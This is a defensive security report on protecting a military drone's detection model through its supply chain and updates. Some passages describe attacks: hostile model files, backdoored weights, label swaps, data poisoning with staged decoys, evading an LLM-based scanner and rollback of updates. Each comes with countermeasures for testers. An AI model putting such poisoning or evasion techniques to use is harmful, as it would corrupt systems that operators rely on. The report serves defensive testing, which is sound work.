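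False alarms are a problem too, because people learn to ignore them. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files. Many detectors in the YOLO family need a function that attackers also use, so the function's name alone isn't enough to identify a hostile file. Qin and colleagues also tried three scanners on seven hostile files with unusual packaging. None of the scanners could analyse any of the files, although machine-learning libraries could open them. A registry should therefore reject any file that it can't scan.

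The DITTO scanner traces how a file uses each suspicious function without running the file, then uses a language model to assess the purpose. In its developers' tests, DITTO caught all 92 hostile files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. Older scanners did far worse, but nobody had designed those 92 files to fool DITTO. An attacker with a copy of DITTO could keep adjusting a file until the language model classified it as harmless.

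Testers still need to examine the loader when a model is stored in a safer format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown ways to run code through Keras and Skops, two tools that advertise safer loading. Hugging Face labelled two of the exploit files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the Skops format. When the researchers reported a flaw in Keras's "safe mode", Keras's developers fixed it, but Google's security team replied that it would no longer treat the mode as a security boundary.

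Users may not know this. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 practitioners, of whom 44 worried about hostile code when the mode was off and only eight when it was on. A cyber working group should record the loader that opens Dunlin's model at each stage, along with the loader's version and settings.

### Clean files that misidentify vehicles

A safetensors file can hold any numbers, including the weights of a model with a backdoor. Someone with write access to Stockroom could replace version 14 with a model they had trained to overlook launchers under canvas, and every scanner for hostile code would pass the file because it contains none.

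The smaller files around the weights also need checksums. Detectors typically output a number for each type of vehicle, and a separate list turns the numbers into names. An intruder who swapped the lines for trucks and missile launchers in Dunlin's list would make it label every missile launcher as a truck, without changing the weights. Another file might set the minimum confidence score for drawing a box around a vehicle. Raising that threshold from 50% to 90% would hide the vehicles with the lowest scores, which probably include the camouflaged ones.

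*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other supporting files that developers often leave unsigned when they sign a model's weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent that attack, but publishers on open model sites rarely do this.

Swapping a label is simpler still. Suppose version 12 often missed covered launchers and the maker corrected this in version 13. An intruder could move the "approved for flight" label back to version 12 without altering any model file, and version 12 would still pass its checksum and signature checks. To prevent this, the programme office could sign a short approval statement that names the version, its hash, the permitted use and an expiry date. The deployment tool would then accept the label only if a current approval matched the file.

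A model registry needs to keep old versions in case a new one fails. The Department of Defense tailoring guide's list of controls for developing models includes both keeping previous configurations and removing previous versions of software. The department doesn't explain how to reconcile the two in a registry. One way would be to move old versions to an archive that deployment tools can't reach and require two people to restore one. The same list includes "dual authorization" for changes.

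### Theft of the weights

A thief needs only read permission to copy a model file from Stockroom, and copying it changes nothing there. If Dunlin's detector has 25 million weights of four bytes each, the file is about 100 megabytes, which might be too small to set off an alarm for unusually large transfers. With the file, the enemy could test camouflage on the detector itself instead of training a substitute model. The Department of Defense's list of threats to AI systems in use includes full model access, model replication and theft of intellectual property.

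Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it does little against a thief using an account authorized to read the decrypted file. Stockroom should therefore limit who can download weights and log each download. The group needs separate entries in the attack surface table for permission to read weights, upload files and move labels, because each permission allows a different attack.

### Flaws in the registry software

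Those permissions work only if the software enforces them correctly. MLflow has had several serious flaws in 2026, and public records show how they could lead to the failures described above.

In February, NVD's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) recorded that MLflow came with a default password that a remote attacker could use to act as the administrator. *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. An intruder with administrator access could presumably change approvals as well as files.

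Two records from May 2026 describe such flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) describes one that let attackers overwrite other users' model files when a particular storage mode was on. OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) covers functions that anyone could reach without logging in, even though the administrator had turned authentication on. A working group that saw "login required" in the settings would have recorded an access control that was only partly in place.

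Attackers have exploited at least one flaw in MLflow. On 17 August, MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) gave a severity score of 9.3 to a flaw that let someone without an account make the server fetch information from internal addresses. On a rented cloud computer, one such address may supply the server's passwords and keys for other services. Three days later, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were stealing credentials this way. Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026). The headline of *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (Ahmed, 2026) puts MLflow's downloads at 30 million a month, though downloads are a poor guide to the number of servers at risk.

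General file stores have similar problems. The Hacker News' *CISA Adds 5 Actively Exploited Artifactory, ScreenConnect, and RouterOS Flaws to KEV* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Artifactory, a store for software packages and other files, to its catalogue of products with flaws that attackers are exploiting.

A contractor's registry may run different software, and one with no internet connection is harder to reach. But these are ordinary, catalogued software flaws, so testers' existing scanners should find them. Whether government testers may scan a contractor's registry is both a legal and a technical question.

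### How model signing works

Signing lets a computer reject altered files even if they come from a compromised registry. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that signs the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. For Dunlin, the process would go like this:

1. After training, the maker's signing program computes a hash of every file in the release and puts the hashes in a list.
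2. The program signs the list with the maker's secret key.
3. Stockroom stores the list and the signature beside the files.
4. Before loading the model, the ground station computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. It also checks that the signature came from a signer whom the Army trusts for Dunlin. If either check fails, it refuses to load the model.

*Sentry* (2025) uses Sigstore, a signing system that also logs each signature and the signer's identity. Sigstore issues short-lived keys tied to the signer's online identity (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026), so there is no long-term key to steal. A weapons programme would probably want a private log, because an enemy could use a public one to see when each new version appeared.

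People tend to leave out the last step, which is checking the model's signature at the receiving end. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but this check is still manual, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. A signature gives no protection unless a computer checks it. Dunlin's testers could easily find out whether a ground station does so by changing one byte of a signed model on a test station and trying to load it.

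If an adversary steals the signing key, or takes over the account that requests short-lived keys, they can sign any file and the ground station will accept it. A log of signatures helps because the maker may notice one it did not make. The Army also needs a way to tell ground stations, including those that are offline, to stop trusting the key.

If the adversary controls the build machine instead, the real signer signs a bad file. This happened to the software company SolarWinds, whose customers installed validly signed updates containing an intruder's code. An attacker in Millrace could likewise replace the weights between the end of training and the computation of the first hash. Poisoned training data also produce a correctly signed model with a backdoor.

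The SLSA framework addresses part of this problem by specifying a signed record of which machine built a file, from what inputs and with what settings. A compromised machine could falsify that record, so the strongest check is for someone else to repeat the build on another machine and compare the results.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how feasible this is for one step, compression. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on a small computer, as Dunlin's maker might. The compressed file has a different hash from the file that engineers signed, and whoever compresses it can dishonestly put a valid signature on a copy with a backdoor. None of the 198 compressed language models studied, which were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, came with enough recorded information to repeat the compression under the paper's protocol.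 By comparison, independent builders can reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system.

The gap looks fixable, since Liu and Tsai could reproduce seven of eight compressed files exactly after working out two missing settings for four of the model repositories. Dunlin's maker could record those settings from the start. Repeating an entire training run exactly is usually much harder, because small differences in hardware and in the order of calculations change the weights.

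### Bills of materials and containers

Under the Department of Defense tailoring guide, models should have a software bill of materials. For Dunlin, this list would include the image library and its version, so the maker could quickly check whether a newly reported flaw affected the drone. An ordinary software list might leave out the starting model, the RoadPix photographs and the labelling instructions. CycloneDX, a common standard for these lists, has a machine-learning extension for listing a model's components, and the contract could require it.

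The guide also recommends that programmes add a model's source, training background, scan results and cyber test results to the evidence for the system's security approval. The controls it lists for models include checking provenance and preventing code from running automatically, which would suit pickle files. Each part of the Department decides which of these recommendations to apply.

For models that run in containers (packages that hold a program and the software it needs), the guide points to the Department's security requirements for container platforms. A container can limit the damage from a hostile file if its administrator blocks network access and makes everything outside a working folder read-only. It won't help if it holds the credentials for Stockroom, and it doesn't prevent wrong answers caused by altered weights.

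The guide calls for a secure model catalogue but does not name a military registry. It mentions a tool that the Department's chief digital and AI office uses to move models into operational environments, but does not name that either. It also directs programmes to AI scanning tools on the Joint Engineering and Test Enterprise Portal. A working group can't assume that a central office has already secured its model storage, and should ask the contractor which registry it uses.

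### Where the starting model came from

Dunlin's starting model is open-weight, meaning its publisher lets anyone download the weights. That publisher may also have started from someone else's model. According to *A Framework for the Systematic Review of ML Assets in AI Registries* (2026), some registries document the links between models, while in others users can only infer them.

Flawed models spread when developers reuse them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. Open-source projects still referred to 3,757 of them, and other developers had trained 419 further models from flagged ones. The researchers found no evidence that developers verified where a model came from in the recurring patterns of code that used the flagged models. Some flags are probably false alarms, because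 scanners often misjudge harmless files. The 419 is also probably an undercount, because it depends on uploaders declaring which model they started from.

A derived model can be riskier than a well-made original. Kellas and colleagues found further-trained copies of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 with an extra pickle file recording the training settings, although the original publishers had released those models in safetensors. The maker could therefore receive a pickle file even if the original release had none.

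A publisher's name is not reliable evidence that a model file is genuine. An attacker can register an account whose name differs by one letter from a well-known publisher's, or take over a real account and replace the files. The maker should record the exact version and hash of what it downloaded, keep its own copy, and train only from that copy. If the publisher signs its releases, the maker should check the signature before loading the file for the first time.

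These steps establish which file the maker used and, with a signature, who published it, but not what data the publisher trained it on. Even the publisher may not know everything in a dataset collected from the web. The maker could instead train from scratch on Army footage, but with only 2,000 launcher pictures the model might well be less accurate. It could also choose a publisher that releases its training data and code, so an examiner could inspect those as well as the weights.

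## How do retraining and remote updates reopen the attack surface?

The maker of the Dunlin drone retrains its model on newer footage about every three months, and the Army installs the new weights. Each retraining gives testers a different model to assess and adversaries another chance to interfere with every step that produces it, however carefully the maker guarded the old files.

### One update from start to finish

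Suppose the Army's drones are running version 14 of the model. Since the last retraining they have filmed a million frames, far more than the maker wants to pay Oxbow to label, so a program picks 5,000 for Oxbow's staff to label. The maker's engineers then retrain the model on the old and new pictures together. After testing and approval, version 15 goes out over Towline, the Army's update link.

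| Step | Who can affect the result | Earlier evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Flight crews, and anyone in front of the camera | Tests of the camera and radio |
| Selection | The maker's engineers, and anyone who can make a scene look unusual | Tests of the selection program, if its code and settings are the same |
| Labelling | Oxbow's staff and platform administrators | Oxbow's past accuracy, as a rough guide |
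| Retraining | The maker's engineers and Millrace's administrators | Penetration tests of Millrace, until its software or accounts change |
| Testing | Whoever maintains the test pictures and scoring software | Version 14's scores, as a baseline only |
| Approval | Programme office staff | Reviews of the approval procedure |
| Sending | Towline's administrators and the holders of signing keys | Tests of the link and its signature checks |
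| Installation | Ground crews | Tests of the loading software, if the file format is the same |

Most evidence about equipment still holds after an update, but evidence about the model's answers carries over less easily. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled systems, requires testers to consider that repeated training runs on the same inputs can produce different models. Version 15 could therefore make new mistakes even if the maker had added no pictures.

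A better overall score can hide those mistakes. Suppose version 14 identified 950 of 1,000 test vehicles correctly and version 15 identified 955. Version 15 might have corrected 35 old errors and made 30 new ones, and all 30 could be covered missile launchers. Testers would find this only by comparing the two versions' results picture by picture.

The same manual calls for an independent test set that shares no pictures with the training data, that the developers never see, and that grows over time. It also has testers consider the effects of compressing or converting a model. If the drone runs a compressed copy, scores for the full-size weights in Millrace aren't enough.

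### Poisoning from the roadside

An enemy with no account on any of these computers can still influence the training data, because Dunlin films whatever is on the road below. For example, the enemy could bolt a distinctive panel to the roofs of ordinary supply trucks for several months. Dunlin would film the trucks, Oxbow's staff would correctly label them, and the next model would learn to treat the panel as a sign of a truck. The enemy could then put the same panels on launchers so that the model mistakes them for trucks.

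Every picture in this attack is genuine and every label is correct, so hashes, signatures and labelling votes don't detect it. The attack may still fail, because the model also learns from a launcher's shape. It would be more likely to succeed with a panel that hides most of that shape.

The enemy may need only a few trucks. One truck in view for 20 seconds, at 25 frames a second, appears in 500 frames, so four trucks could supply 2,000. Developers often save on labelling by choosing the frames on which the current model is least confident. If the panels confuse version 14, the selection program could pick most of the 2,000, and they would make up as much as 40% of the new batch of 5,000. If the program instead picked 5,000 frames at random from the million, about ten would show a panel.

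*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated an attack of this kind on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the mail its users receive. The attacker sends messages filled with ordinary words. Recipients correctly mark them as spam, and after retraining, the filter begins to block legitimate mail that contains the same words. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

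Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) trained a small model on a series of tasks with images of handwritten digits, using a method meant to stop it from forgetting earlier tasks. By adding backdoor examples to as little as 1% of the training data for a single task, they could make the model fail on an earlier task whenever the trigger appeared.

The spam experiment resembles Dunlin's situation because the filter retrains periodically, nobody falsifies the labels and the attacker never breaks in. But SpamBayes counts words, and anyone can send it as much mail as they like. The digit experiment used a neural network, as Dunlin does, but the researchers wrote their examples directly into the training data. They also trained on each task in turn, whereas Dunlin's maker mixes old pictures with new ones. Neither experiment involved physical decoys filmed from the air, so they show that the danger is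 plausible but don't give a rate that applies to Dunlin.

Some arithmetic shows why keeping the old pictures should help. Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed a much simpler learner, which stores the average of normal data and accepts a new point only if it lies within a distance *r* of that average. An attacker can drag the average along by always adding points at the very edge. If the learner starts with *n* points and never discards any, moving the average by a distance *D* takes about

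*n* × (e^(*D*/*r*) − 1)

attack points. If it drops an old point for every new one, the attacker needs only about *n* × *D*/*r*. For *n* = 10,000 and *D* = 3*r*, that is roughly 190,000 points against 30,000.

Clean data arriving at the same time limits the attack further. If the attacker supplies a share *s* of the new points and the clean ones stay centred where they were, the average can't move further than *r* × *s*/(1 − *s*). With a 10% share the limit is 0.11*r*, however long the attack lasts. These figures don't apply directly to Dunlin, because a vehicle detector isn't an average and a backdoor may need only a few hundred pictures. But they are a reason to keep old footage and limit how much any one road contributes. A cap of 20 frames per vehicle would cut the four trucks' contribution from 2,000 frames to 80.

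Testers can try this without touching the maker's computers. A friendly unit could drive trucks with panels around a training range while Dunlin films them, and the testers would then count how many frames reach the training set. The maker would need to remove those frames before training a version for flight.

### Sending an update safely

An old model file keeps its valid signature, so an enemy who recorded Towline's traffic last winter could send version 12 again, which is called a rollback attack. To resist it, the drone stores the highest version number it has accepted, in memory that ordinary software can't reset, and rejects anything lower.

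An enemy could also block new versions and let the drone go on believing that it is up to date. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design based on work by Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), deals with this by adding expiry dates. It also divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys. For Dunlin they would work like this:

- The root role lists the keys that the drone should trust for the other roles, and can replace a stolen one.
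- The targets role lists the approved files with their sizes and hashes.
- The snapshot role records which lists belong together, so nobody can pair version 15's weights with version 12's vehicle names.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.

Only the timestamp key has to be on a connected computer all the time. The programme can keep the root keys offline and require signatures from, say, two of three key holders. A thief would then have to steal two keys, which is much harder as long as the holders store them separately.

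Uptane adapts TUF to cars, and its main addition, a second repository, would also suit a weapon. The first repository holds every valid file, signed with offline keys. The second, called the director, specifies which file each vehicle should install. The vehicle accepts an update only if the two agree, and it reports back what it is running. Small onboard computers can run a reduced set of checks while a more powerful one runs them all. Dunlin's ground station could run the full set, but the drone should still check a signature itself in case someone compromises the station.

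Rollback protection makes it harder to return to an old version when a new one turns out to be bad. A common solution is to keep two storage slots. The drone installs version 15 in the spare slot, tests it on a few stored pictures, and raises its version counter only if the answers are right. If the power fails or the answers are wrong, it restarts with version 14. If the problem appears weeks later, the Army can sign the old weights again as version 16. An enemy could keep the drones on an old model by interrupting every installation, so repeated failures should raise an alarm.

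### Slow links and mixed fleets

Dunlin's 100-megabyte model would take about three and a half hours to reach a ground station over a link of 64 kilobits a second. If jamming or terrain left the link up only a tenth of the time, it would take a day and a half. Sending only the differences between versions doesn't shorten this much when retraining has shifted nearly every weight. If the maker retrained 5% of the weights and froze the rest, sending only the retrained weights would take about ten minutes. The station would then have to rebuild the full file and check its hash before loading it.

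Expiry dates on such links also need care. If the timestamp lasts a day and a unit is out of contact for a week, the drone will reject an update that crews bring on a disc unless they also bring a fresh timestamp. A timestamp that lasts a month avoids this but lets an enemy withhold new versions for a month unnoticed. The drone also needs a trustworthy clock to check whether the timestamp has expired.

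The Department of War manual on cyber testing during development gives testers grounds to examine all of this. It calls for tests in contested conditions, including disconnected, intermittent and low-bandwidth links, and requires testers to evaluate the draft procedures for installing updates and verifying a system's configuration. In one useful test, testers would cut the link halfway through a transfer, replay an old package and measure how long the unit takes to recover.

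During a slow rollout, some drones will have version 15 while others still have version 14. Three model versions and two ground software versions make six combinations, and testers may have tried only one. An analyst may also see two drones label the same vehicle differently, so each picture should carry its model's version number. Mixed versions can also help, since a disagreement between them could expose a backdoor introduced by the latest training data.

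### Updating faster than anyone can test

The Navy's Project AMMO, run with the Defense Innovation Unit, concerns models that help underwater drones recognize mines. It reportedly cut the time to update the models from about six months to days.

Field tests can't always speed up to match the pace of updates. Suppose the Army wants 95% confidence that version 15 misses fewer than 1% of covered launchers. Even if it misses none, testers need 299 trials, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ falls below 0.05. At 20 passes over a launcher each day, the trials take 15 days. With a new version every week, the fleet would always be flying a model that hadn't finished its trials.

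Tests on stored pictures are much quicker than flight trials, since a computer can score thousands of pictures in minutes, but they can't include a disguise that nobody has photographed yet. A programme could run the stored tests on every version, save flight trials for larger changes, and limit new versions to a few drones at first. The Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems says operational testing must keep pace with the model's development and continue after the system enters service, but that is hard with a fixed number of test flights.

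Slow updates are dangerous too, because a drone with a known weakness stays in use for longer. Electronic warfare units have faced this conflict between speed and testing for decades with their mission data, the threat files they update in service. Whether each new model also needs a new security authorization depends on the official boundary of the authorized system. A working group should look closely at any emergency route that skips tests, since an adversary might create an emergency to exploit it.

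### The supplier's own access

Secure delivery keeps outsiders from changing the weights, but the supplier still controls what goes into them. That control became a legal issue in 2026, when the Department designated Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then made two designations. They rest on different laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a court brief, so two courts have ruled on much the same facts.

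The Department's case began with a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared that the model could contain hidden backdoors or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

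Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its distrust of the company. In August the judge held the designation unlawful, in part because it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

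The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to not perform functions the Department considered necessary.

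The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the danger might lie in future versions of Claude. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Department can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The judges also held that the law requires no bad motive. They had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which applied a narrower definition.

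Judge Henderson dissented. In her view, the law covers deliberate subversion and deception, and a contractor that openly enforces its terms is doing neither. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that court. It argued that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

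On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

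The two rulings are easier for a tester to reconcile than their outcomes suggest, because neither depends on Anthropic being able to alter a model that is already running. The supplier can change the model only by releasing a new version, which the customer can examine before installing. If the model ran on the supplier's own servers, the supplier could replace it between one question and the next.

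How much that examination achieves depends on what the supplier has done. If a new version openly refuses certain tasks, testers will find out as soon as they try those tasks. Replacing the model is harder. Six months after the designation, the Department still hadn't finished moving its classified work to other companies' models. A secret backdoor is much harder to find than an open refusal, but that is true of any supplier's model, even if the company accepts every contract term. The California judge noted that the record contained no discussion of why tests before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. Research on backdoors offers a reason, but it applies to other companies' models as well as Anthropic's.

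Dunlin's maker belongs in the attack surface table for the same reason, whether or not the Army trusts its motives. The working group should find out whether the maker can send a version through Towline without Army approval, and whether its equipment on that link has a remote maintenance account. Under an arrangement like Uptane's, the maker would sign the files and the Army would run the director, so neither could install a model alone. The contract should also give the Army the weights, training data and code, because a fleet that depends on the maker for retraining could be stuck with version 14 if the maker withdrew.

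## What does electronic warfare reprogramming show about updating fielded models?

Air forces were sending new recognition files to aircraft in service decades before those aircraft carried trained models. Many combat aircraft have a radar warning receiver, which detects radar signals and identifies the type of radar for the crew. Some also have a jammer, which transmits signals to confuse the radar. Both depend on mission data, files of threat signatures and responses. If the enemy retunes a missile radar, a receiver with an old file may identify it as harmless, much as the Dunlin drone's model might mistake a launcher under a new cover for a truck.

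The US military calls revising these files "reprogramming." The first edition of *Air Force Instruction 10-703* cited an October 1986 joint plan for coordinating the work.

### From a new signal to a new file

The procedure is set out in the Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), a manual that Luke Air Force Base's *SERENE BYTE/PACER WARE Procedures* (2024) put into local effect. It works roughly like this:

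1. Intelligence agencies collect signals and store them in shared databases. Analysts and software flag any that differ from what the databases hold. Aircrews can also start the process by reporting that their equipment got something wrong.
2. A reprogramming centre can ask intelligence analysts whether the change is real. It starts work without waiting for the answer.
3. The centre's engineers assess the effect on each system and agree a response with the commands concerned. They can rewrite the file, but they can also do nothing, change tactics, change the hardware or buy new hardware.
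4. If they rewrite the file, they test it in a laboratory with real equipment, a computer simulation or "critical analysis", which presumably means expert reasoning. They also test it in flight if required.
5. The centre distributes the file over a classified network, with messages that explain its effects and how to load it.
6. A higher command authorizes its use, and the unit's commander decides whether to load it. Maintenance crews install it with a portable loading device.
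7. The unit reports back within 72 hours of finishing, including any problems.

The centre holds routine changes for the next scheduled update. It aims to release the file within 72 hours of validating an urgent need, or within 24 hours for an emergency in combat. Complicated changes can take longer.

The work can go much faster. SLDinfo's *The Evolution of AWACS Capabilities to Contribute to Joint Electronic Warfare* (2022) describes a demonstration in which the crew of an E-3G, a radar surveillance aircraft, sent signal data to the 36th Electronic Warfare Squadron on the ground. Within an hour the squadron had analysed the data, corrected the file and sent it back for the crew to load during the same flight.

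### Ukraine's F-16s

In 2024 another unit, the 68th Electronic Warfare Squadron, prepared mission data for the F-16 fighters that Denmark and the Netherlands were giving Ukraine. It worked with Danish and Norwegian specialists, according to Aronson's *Dominate the spectrum*, the Air Force's own account. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the squadron did not know the aircraft's electronic warfare system and relied on data from Denmark and Norway to learn it.

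In an Air Force press release quoted by Defense One (2024), the squadron's director said that the team had worked out the system in two weeks, then travelled to a partner country to develop the file. The director called this "not our standard operating procedure". The two weeks cover learning the system but may not include writing and testing the file.

Ukraine agreed to send back data from combat. Foreign customers usually supply data from training, where an enemy's radars may not appear. A country at war may also use radar modes that it hid in peacetime. The War Zone's *Electronic Warfare Systems On Ukraine’s F-16s Getting Specially Tuned To Russian Threats* adds that the results should also improve equipment for the United States and other allies.

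For a cyber working group, the case adds two allied governments' data and recordings made within range of Russian transmitters to the map of sources. Russia could transmit misleading signals for the aircraft to record, just as an enemy could stage trucks on a road for Dunlin to film. But an analyst who suspects a trick has an advantage over Dunlin's maker, because the false signal has to become a written entry before it affects an aircraft.

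### The F-35's laboratory

The F-35 fighter needs better mission data than its laboratory can test. Programmers at the US Reprogramming Laboratory, on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, write the mission data files. According to The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War*, the aircraft's sensors use the files to recognize threats, ignore friendly signals and work out safe routes, and programmers have to tailor the files to each region.

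The 2018 edition of *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, an annual review by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), found that the laboratory could produce working files but lacked the equipment to test them fully under stress, which mostly means many signals at once. 100 types of radar can form 4,950 different pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and a laboratory can only reproduce as many signals together as its generators allow.

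A year later DOT&E reported the same shortfall. The programme had budgeted for some of the missing tools, but they were already "late to need" for aircraft in service. Formal operational testing had also started late, partly because testers were waiting for the final software and its mission data.

In fiscal 2020 the F-35 programme office cut the laboratory's funding, which ended flight-test support for new mission data and left only the laboratory tests that DOT&E considered inadequate. The programme planned to deliver each package of software and supporting files within six months of finishing its flight tests, but mission data updates usually took longer. In its fiscal 2021 report, DOT&E still recommended that the programme finish defining what the laboratory needed for the next generation of F-35 upgrades.

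Cyber testers have also tested the laboratory itself, and that precedent is more directly useful for Dunlin. DOT&E confirmed in the fiscal 2023 edition that testers had examined the laboratory by the end of 2020 as part of the F-35's initial operational testing. In fiscal 2024 they began cooperative and adversarial assessments of it, which DOT&E expected to continue into the following year. Operational testers have therefore already extended both stages of cyber testing from a weapon to the laboratory that writes its recognition files.

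How that work ended is unclear. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026 and covering fiscal 2025, does not mention the laboratory or mission data, so it does not show whether the equipment shortfall has been fixed since 2021. Testers carried out only three of the nine cyber tests planned for fiscal 2025, mainly because the cyber team had lost many people.

### Why an analyst can read a signature

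A simplified entry for an imaginary missile radar might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 9.20 to 9.40 gigahertz |
| Time between pulses | 480 to 520 microseconds |
| Pulse length | 0.8 to 1.2 microseconds |
| Identity | Missile radar |
| Response | Warn the crew and start jamming |

The receiver measures an incoming signal and looks for an entry whose limits contain all three measurements. If the enemy starts using 9.50 gigahertz, an analyst can raise the entry's upper frequency limit from 9.40 to 9.55. This can change the identity assigned only to signals between 9.40 and 9.55 gigahertz that also fit the other two ranges.

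The analyst can then check for side effects. Two entries can be confused only if their ranges overlap on every field. Two ranges overlap when each one's lower limit is no greater than the other's upper limit. In a file of 2,000 entries, a computer can compare the changed entry with the other 1,999 almost instantly. If the changed entry overlaps with the entry for a friendly weather radar, the analyst finds out before anyone flies.

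Sabotage is visible in the same way. If an intruder changed the identity from "missile radar" to "weather radar", a reviewer comparing the old and new files would see one altered line and know what it did. The reviewer would still need the source data to judge whether a plausible number was true. In December 2024, the commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which now includes the reprogramming squadrons, was looking for tools to automate parts of the work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *mission data files*. Automation needn't make the files harder to review, since an analyst could read an entry written by software as easily as one written by a person.

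A change to Dunlin's weights has no such reading. Suppose one weight goes from 0.0132 to 0.0129. For a small change *δ* in weight *w*ᵢ, the model's output on a picture *x* changes by about

*δ* × ∂*f*(*x*; *w*)/∂*w*ᵢ

The second factor, the output's sensitivity to that weight, depends on the picture. The same change might slightly raise the model's score for a truck in one frame and slightly lower its score for a launcher in another. An engineer can calculate the effect on any picture they have, but the weight has no meaning they could look up, and retraining changes millions of weights together. Tools that highlight which parts of a picture influenced an answer can help explain a known mistake, but they don't list the pictures on which version 15's answer will differ from version 14's.

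In practice, a receiver first has to sort overlapping pulses from many radars, and it can still sort them incorrectly when the mission data entries are readable. DOT&E found that some F-35 software changes disrupted functions that had been working, because the aircraft's hardware, software, weapons and mission data are so closely connected. A readable file therefore still needs testing, though less than an unreadable one.

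### Mission data and weights compared

| | Mission data | Dunlin's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | An analyst can read each entry's limits and response | No weight stands for a particular vehicle |
| Size | Varies widely | 25 million numbers, about 100 megabytes |
| Locality of a change | One entry, if the analyst chooses | Nearly every weight after full retraining |
| Regression testing | Testers can concentrate on signals near the change, then repeat a standard set | A change could affect any picture |
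| Urgency | Release within 24 hours is the goal in an emergency | Retraining every three months |
| Custody of source data | Mostly named intelligence and military organizations | The Army, a labelling firm and public volunteers |
| Loading device | Portable military loaders | The ground station |

Size is the weakest of these contrasts. The National Interest describes the F-35's files as massive, so the difference in size may be large only for older receivers.

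A more important difference is in regression testing, which means repeating old tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything. Testers of Dunlin can repeat a stored set of pictures, but they have no equivalent of the strip between 9.40 and 9.55 gigahertz on which to concentrate their tests. Regression testing can fall short even for conventional software. In fiscal 2025, F-35 testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on one software version, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing.

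Custody of the data also differs, though a programme could partly fix this. In the Air Force's system, the National Air and Space Intelligence Center hosts the main database and a Defense Intelligence Agency centre manages it. Separate analysts judge whether a reported change in a threat is genuine. The Department of the Air Force also sorts the data by origin: red for adversaries, grey for other foreign militaries, blue for US forces and white for commercial systems. Dunlin's maker could similarly label every training picture by source, and the Army could name an office outside the company to confirm that a supposedly new launcher is real. Neither step would make RoadPix trustworthy, since anyone could still upload to it.

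### The loader as a way in

The Department's 2025 guidebook for operational cyber testing has testers consider mission loaders as part of the attack surface. A loader carries files from a computer on the ground to an aircraft's internal systems, often for one aircraft after another, so an intruder who alters one loader may reach a whole squadron. Loaders are easy to overlook because they are in a maintenance shop most of the time.

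The Department of the Air Force names several types of device, including program loader verifiers and memory loader verifiers. Reprogramming centres must check that routine and urgent mission data work with these devices before release. In an emergency, they release the file first and run the compatibility tests afterwards.

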